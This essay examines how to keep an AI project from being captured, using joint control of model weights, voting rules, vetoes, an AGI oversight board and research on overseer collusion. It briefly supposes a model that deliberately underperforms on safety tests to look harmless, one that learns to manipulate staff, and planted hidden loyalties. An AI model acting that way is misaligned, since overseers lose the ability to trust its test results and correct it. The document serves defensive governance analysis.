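The attackers tricked the signers into approving the attack, so they did not need to steal the signers' keys. Bybit's staff prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the page so that it behaved differently only for Bybit. The signers saw the transfer they expected, but they were signing an instruction that replaced the program controlling the wallet (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth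 Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The new program gave the attackers control of the wallet and no longer required three signatures.

Each signer had a second chance to catch this, because the keys were on separate hardware devices. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices. Checking them would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues compare how the real and false requests would look on such devices, and the differences are in strings of code that few people could interpret. Bybit had also made a similar legitimate transaction before. Bybit's AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft, perhaps because a transaction with all the right signatures looks normal.

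The shared page was a common cause of failure, like the paperwork at Minot, except that here someone created it deliberately. A sound scheme needs keys with separate owners, which Ronin lacked, and signers with separate ways of seeing what they are approving, which Bybit lacked.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that could make only the few kinds of transfer Bybit needed and describe each in readable words. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. This service would need the power to block transactions, because at Bybit the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, and the signatures were enough for it to go through.

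An AI project could likewise limit requests to use its weights to a short list of permitted actions. Each approver's device would read the request directly and display it in plain words. The device's software would come from a different supplier than the system that sent the request.

### Weights in storage

Divided keys suit weights in storage, such as backups, retired models and models too dangerous to use. An encryption key is tiny however large the file is, so the project can encrypt the weights once and split only the key. A thief who copied the encrypted file would still need three of five pieces of the key to read it.

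Holders could also lose their pieces. If three of the five did, nobody could ever read the file again. A company worried about this will be tempted to keep an unencrypted spare, which would defeat the scheme. A yearly inventory of the pieces, like the one for the root key, is a better safeguard.

The project also has to encrypt every copy. During training, the weights exist in readable form on thousands of chips and are saved repeatedly. Someone who kept one of those saved copies could use the model without the approvers. Like the hash check, divided keys don't protect against a loyalty planted during training.

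### Weights in use

A model that serves the public runs around the clock, and ordinary chips need its weights in readable form. Even if three approvers had to consent before the model was loaded, an administrator who controls the machines can then copy the weights out of memory. The root key avoids this problem because its sealed device can do all the signing, so the key never has to leave. The key is only 2,048 bits long, whereas the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would be about four billion times as long, and using them takes racks of specialised chips.

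Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, goes some way towards letting people run a model as threshold signers use their key, without anyone ever having the whole thing. *Cerium* (2025) describes a system that uses it to run AI models across several chips. The system encrypts the user's question but leaves the weights unencrypted on the server. This protects users from the company, but joint control of a model requires protecting the weights from the people running the server. Encrypting the weights as well is possible in principle, but it would increase the already large amount of computation required.

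Confidential computing is closer to practical use. It relies on a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that the chip has built-in keys and encrypts data before it leaves the processor. The enclave can also prove remotely that it is running the expected code on genuine hardware, which is called attestation. Google DeepMind thinks enclaves could in principle protect a model from the start of training onwards, but are easier to use for running a finished model.

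Combining an enclave with secret sharing could give several people joint control over a running model. The enclave would serve as Shamir's cheque-signing device. Each approver would check its attestation and send their piece of the key straight to it, and the enclave would rebuild the key where no administrator could read it.

Much would depend on who chooses the code. If the chief executive could approve a new version alone, that version could export the weights, so the approvers would have to consent to every code change too. They would also have to trust the chipmaker, and the company would have physical possession of the machines and plenty of time to attack them. Even a perfect enclave would only prevent copying. Someone who had captured the project could still ask the model to plan a coup through the normal interface, unless the approved code also restricted or recorded such requests.

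### What exists so far

Parts of this are commercially available. Intel and AMD processors support enclaves, as does NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a platform from the company Manifold Labs that runs customers' work in encrypted virtual machines on hardware that other people operate. The operators are not supposed to see what runs on their machines, which is the right kind of separation, but joint approval would need a further layer to protect the customer's organisation from its own leaders.

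It is less clear how well enclaves work at the scale of a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can already protect weights, but notes that most confidential computing still runs on general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption could cause unacceptable delays for some AI work, and that an auditor may learn little about a cluster of many chips from trusted evidence from one. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance among the field's security priorities. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which has yet to be designed and built, came eighth.

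Joint control built into AI chips is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, including multiparty cryptographic control of training runs. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on each chip would each check a digital licence and count down an allowance of computation. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. If each licence needed signatures from three separate bodies, a company could not finish a large training run without their continued consent. Ansari considers enforcement inside the chip one of the least mature of the 20 mechanisms.

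Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because making tampering impossible is too much to ask. That standard is sensible for checking whether a country has kept to a limit on training, but it is too weak for keeping weights secret, because discovering the tampering does not retrieve weights that have already been copied.

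Ansari cites an estimate that counting computation on the chip, a mechanism related to licence checks, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If licence checks took as long and chipmakers started now, the checks would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Until then, a company that wants joint control of a running model will have to rely partly on dividing administration of its machines among people who do not answer to the same executive.

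## Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

Locks and divided keys can enforce a voting rule, but someone has to choose the rule first. In the earlier table of approval errors, each approver was either honest or corrupt. Real committee members also disagree in good faith, bargain with each other and miss meetings, and the voting rule affects who benefits when they do.

### From a simple majority to unanimity

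*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 book on how people would choose a constitution, describes two effects of raising a committee's voting threshold. The harm that a member expects from decisions taken against their wishes falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because the member can then block anything harmful. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the threshold, very steeply near unanimity. The best threshold minimises the total of the expected harm and the time and effort, and it usually lies somewhere between the lowest threshold and unanimity.

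The steep rise comes from hold-outs. Suppose seven partners would gain $70 million by pooling their chips. If five of them must consent and one demands $40 million, the others can seek someone else's consent instead. If all seven must consent, nobody is replaceable, and each can hold out for nearly the whole gain. Requiring slightly less than unanimity therefore makes agreement much easier. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in how a plot of land is used. Getting the consent of just over 80% is much easier than getting everyone's, because no single owner can block the change to demand a large payment.

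Buchanan and Tullock conclude that different decisions need different rules. People who could lose their property will want near-unanimity and accept long negotiations to get it, but they will accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. Buchanan and Tullock also point out that if the common good were easy to identify and everyone pursued it, letting one benevolent person decide everything could make sense. The case for a slower process depends on people having different interests, which also make capture possible.

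Their account has an important gap when applied to an AI project, because unanimity protects members only from harm the committee causes by acting. If six members want to stop a dangerous training run and the seventh refuses, the run continues and all seven are exposed to the danger.

### When more members help

Honest disagreement can be useful, because one member may notice what another missed. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a larger group will do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers majority votes between two options, as when a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. It has two conditions:

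1. Each member is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. Members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This assumes groups with an odd number of members, which avoids ties. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

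| Members | Majority is right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the last column, where members are more often wrong than right, every added member makes the committee less reliable. Experts could easily be wrong this often. If a model deliberately underperforms on safety tests, honest people who read the results will mostly conclude that it is harmless, and having a hundred more people read them makes that wrong verdict more likely.

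Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are still fallible but do better than small ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false report misleads every member, and that otherwise each is right 60% of the time. A committee of 101 would then be right about 88% of the time, and adding members could never raise that above 90%. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) also argue that the two conditions conflict. For example, members who discuss the evidence may become better informed but also pick up one another's mistakes. A committee can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independence by having members write down a provisional verdict before they talk.

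Condorcet's theorem is about honest mistakes, so it offers no protection against members who know the right answer and vote the other way. Protection against them depends on how many votes a captor needs, which depends on what happens when the committee can't agree.

### The default

Every voting rule has a default, which is the outcome when too few members vote for a change. Suppose a captor wants a training run to go ahead, and a committee of seven oversees it. The run might need the committee's approval to proceed, or it might proceed unless the committee votes to stop it.

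| Votes required | Members the captor needs if the vote is to proceed | Members the captor needs if the vote is to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

If a change takes k of n votes, any n − k + 1 members can block it. When a project needs a unanimous vote to proceed, any member can stop it, but when it needs a unanimous vote to stop, a captor with one loyal member on a committee of seven can keep it going against the other six. Raising the threshold therefore makes capture harder if the vote is to proceed and easier if the vote is to stop. When the threshold is a simple majority of all seven members, the default (what happens if the vote fails) matters only if someone is absent, because an absence has the same effect as a vote for the default.

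A project can end up with the wrong default by accident. If a board approves a research programme with no end date, anyone who later wants to stop it has to gather the votes. Permissions that expire, like Anthropic's temporary access to model weights, instead require whoever wants to continue to get approval again.

### Vetoes in Warsaw, Geneva and New York

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, had one of the strongest vetoes in history. Under the *liberum veto*, or free veto, a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. A deputy first ended a session this way in 1652. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

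The veto meant that Poland's neighbours needed to bribe only one deputy to stop the Sejm from paying for a larger army. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve it. Nobles sometimes got round the veto by forming a "confederation", a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority. Poland abolished the veto in its constitution of May 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

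A veto over every decision is safe only if inaction is safe, and for Poland it was not. An AI project with capable rivals may be in a similar position. The *liberum veto* was also far too broad, since an objection to one law voided all the others. A member of an AI project's board should be able to block a particular training run without also cancelling last month's security improvements. If a veto makes ordinary work impossible, people will look for a way around it, as the Poles did with the confederation.

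Any member state of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can veto the appointment of judges to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, because appointments require consensus. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and each appeal needs three judges. The United States, which complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority, blocked all new appointments from 2017 onwards. By December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that judge's term ended a year later. By early 2025, 130 member states backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had blocked it more than 80 times.

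The WTO uses the opposite default for the rulings themselves. A ruling takes effect unless every member state, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This was meant to stop the losing side from vetoing a ruling against it. But governments could still block appointments to the appeals court, which now has no members. A country that loses at the first stage can therefore appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect.

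Someone trying to capture an AI project could do the same by leaving its overseers' seats vacant. Letting overseers stay until a successor arrives would prevent vacancies, but it would also let a captor keep friendly overseers in place by blocking their replacements. A safer rule would have a second body make the appointment if the first fails to do so within, say, 90 days.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows how negotiators can make a veto help restore sanctions rather than block them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Restoring sanctions would normally take a new Security Council resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, if a party reported that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments,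 the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* describes snapback as a process "that cannot be blocked".

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions took effect again on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After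 UN Sanctions Return*. Russia did not accept this, and its representative had told the Council two days earlier that there would be no snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The clause had already caused a dispute about who could use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution gave it a "fixed right" to do so. Most of the Security Council disagreed and the attempt failed. A similar clause for an AI project should specify who can trigger it and how they lose that right.

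Snapback also didn't cover the people who monitor the sanctions. In September 2026, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* described the committee that oversees the sanctions as largely paralysed, with no chair and no panel of experts. In March, Russia and China had tried to stop the Security Council from discussing the committee, but they lost by eleven votes to two with two abstentions because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 17 September, a US proposal to extend the experts' mandate for a year received the same tally, but this time Russia and China could use their vetoes, and the proposal failed (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

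The sanctions are in force, but the United Nations has no expert panel to report who is breaking them. The same could happen to an AI project whose rules halt training automatically but leave the appointment of inspectors to a later vote. The inspectors' posts, budget and access should take effect at the same time as the halt.

### An expert board for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a voting system for a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project. The design is mainly meant to prevent people from losing control of the AI or seriously misusing it, but a board that can halt training would also make the project harder to capture.

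The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership. Its main powers would be to approve or reject the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of finished models for specified kinds of research inside the project. An act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The board could also demand reports from the technical teams and would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

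Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two nuclear regulators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. But the Department of Energy can reject the board's recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding powers more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set policy for civilian reactors.

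Qualified board members would be harder to find than in nuclear safety, because people disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. If such people sat on the board, they might not meet Condorcet's first condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

Each large model would have to pass four kinds of checkpoint:

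1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, which improves the model in particular areas and adds safety features.
3. Before anyone uses the model inside the project. The board could allow some uses and refuse others.
4. Before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The model would advance only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so the board wouldn't have to rely only on the people who built the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suspects that it may be impossible to make a watertight safety case for very advanced models before they are trained, and accepts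 that the project would then have to pause.

A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk decisions that the board could reverse, such as approving a new testing method or changing what the teams must report. Deploying a new model internally or resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority. This matches Buchanan and Tullock's advice to accept a slower process where a bad decision would do the most harm.

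Danger could also appear between checkpoints, and the first person to notice might be junior. Any member of the technical staff could therefore halt a training run by telling a designated contact, who would carry out the instruction without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, and would stay away from the model during their turn in case it had learned to manipulate people.

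Keeping the run paused would take increasingly senior approval. Within an hour, the person who called the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt through the same contact. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the system to Toyota's factories, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it.

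### Where the design could fail

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the board or the supermajority. If it had five members and a two-thirds rule, four would have to agree, so any two could block approval. They might refuse to approve a safe model until the project funded their favourite research. The design reduces this risk by restricting the board to technical safety, which leaves it less to bargain over. It also splits one large decision into several smaller ones, and Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that people gain less by being stubborn when less is at stake in each agreement. But every checkpoint is a new opportunity to hold out. The board could require members who vote no to identify in writing which part of the safety case fails, so that others can judge whether the objection is genuine.

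Pressure for speed is probably the bigger danger. A board that believes a rival country is months from AGI may accept a weak safety case, and a false intelligence report could mislead all its members at once. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe they had rushed because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. The people building the AI might also exaggerate the threat to justify going faster, so the proposal has a separate group track rivals. This helps, but a president who wanted speed could still put pressure on both groups.

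AI that does research would add to the pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that speeding up development thirtyfold could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review, and proposes a hard limit on how much AI may accelerate the work. Without such a limit, the fourth kind of checkpoint could produce many requests for extra access. A board of five would then either delay the work or start approving requests without reading them, much as the crews at Minot skipped their checks.

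Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the emergency pause for sabotage, and tries to limit the damage by requiring senior approval after about an hour. False alarms would probably waste little training time. If 500 staff each raised one every five years and each alarm stopped training for an hour, a continuous training programme would lose about 100 hours a year, or a little over 1% of its time. A saboteur could call one halt after another, but they would have to do it openly, and the project could require a second person to support repeat requests from the same employee. The president's halt is easier to abuse, because a president could stop all training until the project's leaders agreed to an unrelated demand.

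A captor inside the project would be more interested in ending a pause early, and it is unclear whether a run stays paused by default. Resuming training takes a supermajority of the board, which favours caution. But if a pause also needs senior approval to continue beyond the first hour, a manager could end it before the board heard about it by refusing to sign. A safer rule would keep the run paused until the risk team had examined the evidence and, if the team found the threat credible, until the board voted to resume. The single contact is also a weak point, because a captor who controlled that person could have every request to halt ignored. Having two contacts, either of whom could stop the run, would fix this with little extra effort.

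The board could also become too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse would let it halt development, but others would decide how to use AI against rivals or whether to negotiate with them. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between safety and strategy, and leaves the wider risk of concentrated power for other work. None of the four checkpoints covers copying the weights, changing the model specification or dismissing an overseer, so a captor could do all three without asking the board.

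If the board copied the nuclear model's appointment rules, the president's party could hold three of the five seats. Three votes would fall short of a four-vote supermajority, but they would be enough to change what the technical teams must report if that decision took only a simple majority. The board could later reverse the change, but if it stops receiving bad news, it may never learn that it has a reason to do so. Loosening a reporting rule should therefore take a supermajority, while a simple majority should be enough to tighten one.

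A president might also try to remove members, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the law counted a supermajority only among the members still in office, a president could dismiss two opponents from a five-member board and then need just two of the remaining three votes. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, those dismissals would halt new training runs until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement.

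## How overseers collude

A captor who cannot outvote or dismiss the overseers can try to make a deal with them. Collusion is a secret agreement to defeat a check, either among the overseers or between them and the people they oversee. Money can secure such an agreement, but other means are often more useful.

### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels. A principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent because the principal can't. Tirole's examples include a manager supervising a worker for a shareholder, and a PhD adviser supervising a student for the economics profession. In an AI project, the principal might be the board, the agent a training team and the supervisor a safety tester. The paper is an early version of an economic model that appeared in its standard form in 1986.

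Suppose a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample to tell the owner how many are faulty. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report is bad. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain by hiding the faults, because the worker keeps the full wage and gives the engineer some of it. In Tirole's most extreme case, where the owner sees only that the parts arrived, the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

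The principal can respond by making an honest report worth more than the bribe. Suppose the head of a training team will lose a $1 million bonus if a tester reports a hidden loyalty in the model. The team head would give up anything short of $1 million to keep the tester quiet. But secret payments are awkward and may have to be made as favours, so each dollar the team head gives up might be worth only 60 cents to the tester. A reward of just over $600,000 for reporting would beat any bribe. If one model in ten had such a loyalty, the reward would cost an average of about $60,000 per model.

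Cutting the bonus to $200,000 would lower the necessary reward to about $120,000, because the team head would have less to protect. Tirole similarly concludes that the threat of collusion limits how strongly an organisation can reward people for results. The scheme also requires that the tester be able to hide evidence but not invent it, or the tester could collect the reward for false alarms.

Rewarding overseers who report collusion works less well against someone trying to capture an entire project. A person who expects to control a government can promise overseers more than any company can pay. If that person is the chief executive, they would also be the one offering the reward for exposing them. The money therefore has to come from someone they don't control, and the same concern applies to whoever selects and pays an auditor.

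### Favours and looking away

Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, which found that foremen usually sided with their employees and told management little about their shops. Long working relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain.

Popularity alone may be enough to make an overseer lenient. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which participants could exaggerate their performance for money, and a leader chose whether to check. Participants thought that leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. A second study found these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An overseer on good terms with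 a training team could become lenient for this reason without anyone proposing a deal.

A company can also reward leniency openly. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, consider a firm that hires lenient officials after they leave a regulator. The firm can't promise the job in a contract, so an official has some reason to doubt that it will follow through. But everyone can see whom the firm hires, so later officials learn that it rewards leniency. Bribes are less effective at showing this because the firm has to hide them.

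Some overseers collude by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what a supervisor found from a deal in which the supervisor stops monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore the second kind if supervision takes little effort and is likely to find something, presumably because the supervisor then has enough reason to look anyway. Searching a model for a hidden loyalty takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to succeed. A project should therefore specify the tests in advance and have someone confirm that the tester ran them.

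### Splitting what supervisors know

A bribe is easier to negotiate when the supervisor knows how much the other side has to hide. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting supervision among several regulators can make capture harder, even if none of them is especially honest.

Suppose a project has failed a safety test and may also have broken a limit on computing power. Exposure of the failed test would cost the project $2 million in delays if it kept to the limit, but $10 million if it broke the limit, because exposure would lead to a wider investigation. A supervisor who sees both the test results and the computing records knows whether the project broke the limit, and if it did, can demand nearly $10 million for staying silent.

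If different supervisors hold the two kinds of evidence, the one with the test results doesn't know whether silence is worth $2 million or $10 million to the project. To be sure that the project accepts, this supervisor can ask for no more than $2 million. An honest principal can then outbid the project with a reward slightly over $2 million instead of slightly over $10 million.

Laffont and Martimort's result depends on supervisors making safe offers of this kind, which the other side accepts no matter how much it has to hide. A supervisor willing to take risks might instead demand $10 million and accept the chance of being refused. The result also depends on the supervisors not sharing information, since two who do can set the price as well as one. But honest supervisors need to share information too, because a hidden loyalty might be visible only to someone who has both the test results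 and the training records. A project could have them send their findings to a third body instead of to each other.

Another option is to separate supervisors in time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, model one monitor who inspects a firm before any accident and another who investigates afterwards. The second monitor might discover a bribe paid to the first as well as the firm's misconduct, so the firm and the first monitor have fewer safe ways to pay each other. Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its Department of Transport used to set safety standards, license airlines and run air traffic control, while also investigating failures in that system. After growing concern about independence, the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. By the same reasoning, the people who clear an AI model for use shouldn't lead the investigation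 when it misbehaves.

However, more supervisors can mean more bribes. Hiriart and colleagues cite earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so the total is excessive. This is most likely where every official can obstruct the firm and nobody designs the system to prevent it.

### Who might talk

Every extra person a captor has to approach might report the approach. Suppose each person reports it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and otherwise joins the plot. The chance that nobody reports the plot is then 0.7³, or about 34%, if it needs three people, and 0.7⁵, or about 17%, if it needs five.

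| People the plot needs | Nobody reports, if each decides independently | Nobody reports, with a 20% chance that a shared tie silences everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 2 | 49% | 59% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% |

The middle column overstates the plotter's chances, because many people would refuse and say nothing, and each quiet refusal forces the plotter to approach someone else. Suppose 20% of those approached would join, 30% would report and 50% would quietly refuse. The chance of finding a recruit before approaching someone who reports is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, so a plotter who needs three recruits succeeds about 6% of the time (0.4³), and one who needs five succeeds about 1% of the time. A plotter who knows colleagues well will do better by starting with the most willing.

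Someone without a vote can still expose a plot. A witness at an internet root key ceremony doesn't approve anything, but a dishonest operator would still have to deceive or recruit them. Adding witnesses therefore gives some of the protection of adding approvers, and unlike an approver, a witness can't hold up a good decision to win concessions.

The right-hand column of the table is less reassuring, because a common cause keeps the plotter's chance of escaping above 20% however many people the plot needs. A shared ideology is one such cause. Board members who all believe their country must build AGI first, whatever the consequences, may regard a request to skip a safety check as patriotic and see nothing to report.

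Fear can keep people silent even when they know something is wrong. If five employees have the same boss, each may expect the other four to say nothing and see no point in losing their job by speaking up alone. The boss may need to punish only one of them to keep the rest quiet.

The members may also all want the same outcome. If everyone on a release committee owns shares that will rise when the model comes out, each of them gains if the others stay silent, and nobody has to pay them to do so.

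### Lying in pairs

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested how people behave when they share a prize. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number on a computer. Player B saw A's report, then did the same. Nobody could check the rolls. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each version of the experiment had 20 pairs, and each pair played 20 rounds.

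| Arrangement | Average number of matches reported in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| One person playing both parts | 11.0 |
| Pairs in which both earn the matching number | 16.3 |
| Pairs in which B earns €1, but only for a match | 12.2 |
| Pairs in which B earns €1 whatever happens | 8.3 |

People lied a lot on their own, but pairs with a shared prize lied more. Half the B players in those pairs reported a match in all 20 rounds. They included all five whose partners reported a six every time, but only five of the other fifteen. Weisel and Shalvi think that one partner's blatant lying was an invitation for the other to lie.

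Paying B a fixed sum roughly halved the number of matches. Paying A a fixed sum reduced matches by about as much, although only B could complete a match, so B players seem to have cared about what their partners stood to gain. A repeat in Britain gave similar results, and doubling the payments made no clear difference. The experiment is a good argument for paying an AI project's approvers a fixed salary, with no shares or release bonuses. Fixed pay wouldn't stop all dishonesty, since B players who received it still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have.

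However, neither player in the experiment had a formal veto or a way to report the other, and the only harm was to the research budget.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the four-eyes principle, or two-person rule, which is commonly recommended for preventing corruption. In the experiment, 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners.

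In each round, a briber with 12 units of money could send some to an official, and the experimenters tripled the amount. An official who accepted then chose whether to favour the briber in return. Doing so cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. "The public" meant other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others.

In the four-eyes versions, two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. Any remaining disagreement counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal.

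With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each gone along 25% of the time and decided independently, about 6% would have succeeded. Among pairs that at first disagreed about returning the favour, 73% in the full-bribe version and 53% in the split version still completed the corrupt deal. The messages help to explain why. Few mentioned the harm to others, and when one did, somebody usually followed it with an argument about future profits.

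The single officials were not necessarily more honest, though. Those who didn't return the favour still kept the bribe, and Schikora found no significant difference between individuals and pairs in whether they accepted it. Pairs were mainly better at keeping their side of a corrupt bargain, which encouraged the briber to pay again. That reliability would help a captor, but the result doesn't establish that two people are easier to corrupt in the first place. The officials also faced no punishment and had nobody to report to.

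The damage came largely from the discussion. Corrupt deals by pairs that had agreed from the start made up about 24% of all cases in the full-bribe version and about 22% in the split version. If any disagreement in the first vote had counted as a final refusal, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one, although they might have voted differently had they known that the first vote was final. The earlier estimate that a captor gets past a three-of-five rule less than 1% of the time depends on approvers deciding separately, and would be too low if a corrupt approver could persuade the others.

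Other evidence is mixed. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the pair on the briber's side instead, which had no effect in one-off games but reduced bribes in repeated ones. *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff) includes the four-eyes principle among the anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. Joint approval can still stop a lone thief, but a project shouldn't assume that a second signature multiplies the protection.

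### Breaking up a deal

One remedy is to give colluders a reason to betray each other. Suppose two overseers each gain $100,000 if their deal stays secret. If one reports it, that person gets immunity and a $50,000 reward, while the other suffers a penalty worth $200,000. An overseer who thinks the other will report with probability p can expect $100,000 × (1 − p) − $200,000 × p from staying silent. This is less than the $50,000 reward if p exceeds one in six. With immunity but no reward, p would have to exceed one in three for reporting to be the better choice. Only the first to report should benefit, because otherwise both could wait to see whether an investigation begins.

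Immunity for those who report, a form of leniency, which is another of the measures on Lambsdorff's list, can backfire. A briber who can report without punishment can threaten to expose an official who took the money and failed to deliver, and so enforce the corrupt deal. Rewards might also tempt someone to recruit colleagues into a plot and then turn them in, so whoever starts a plot shouldn't qualify. A promise of immunity means little to plotters who expect to control the courts afterwards. It is more likely to work early, when success is uncertain and each plotter has more reason to doubt the others.

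Secret ballots make votes harder to buy or punish. If a captor bribes three members of a committee of five to vote for a proposal and it fails, the captor knows that at least one of them didn't vote for it, but not which one. The committee should announce only whether the proposal passed, because a tally of five to nil reveals every vote. Under a unanimity rule, any proposal that passes reveals that every member voted for it. Secret ballots also don't protect against members who want the same outcome as the captor.

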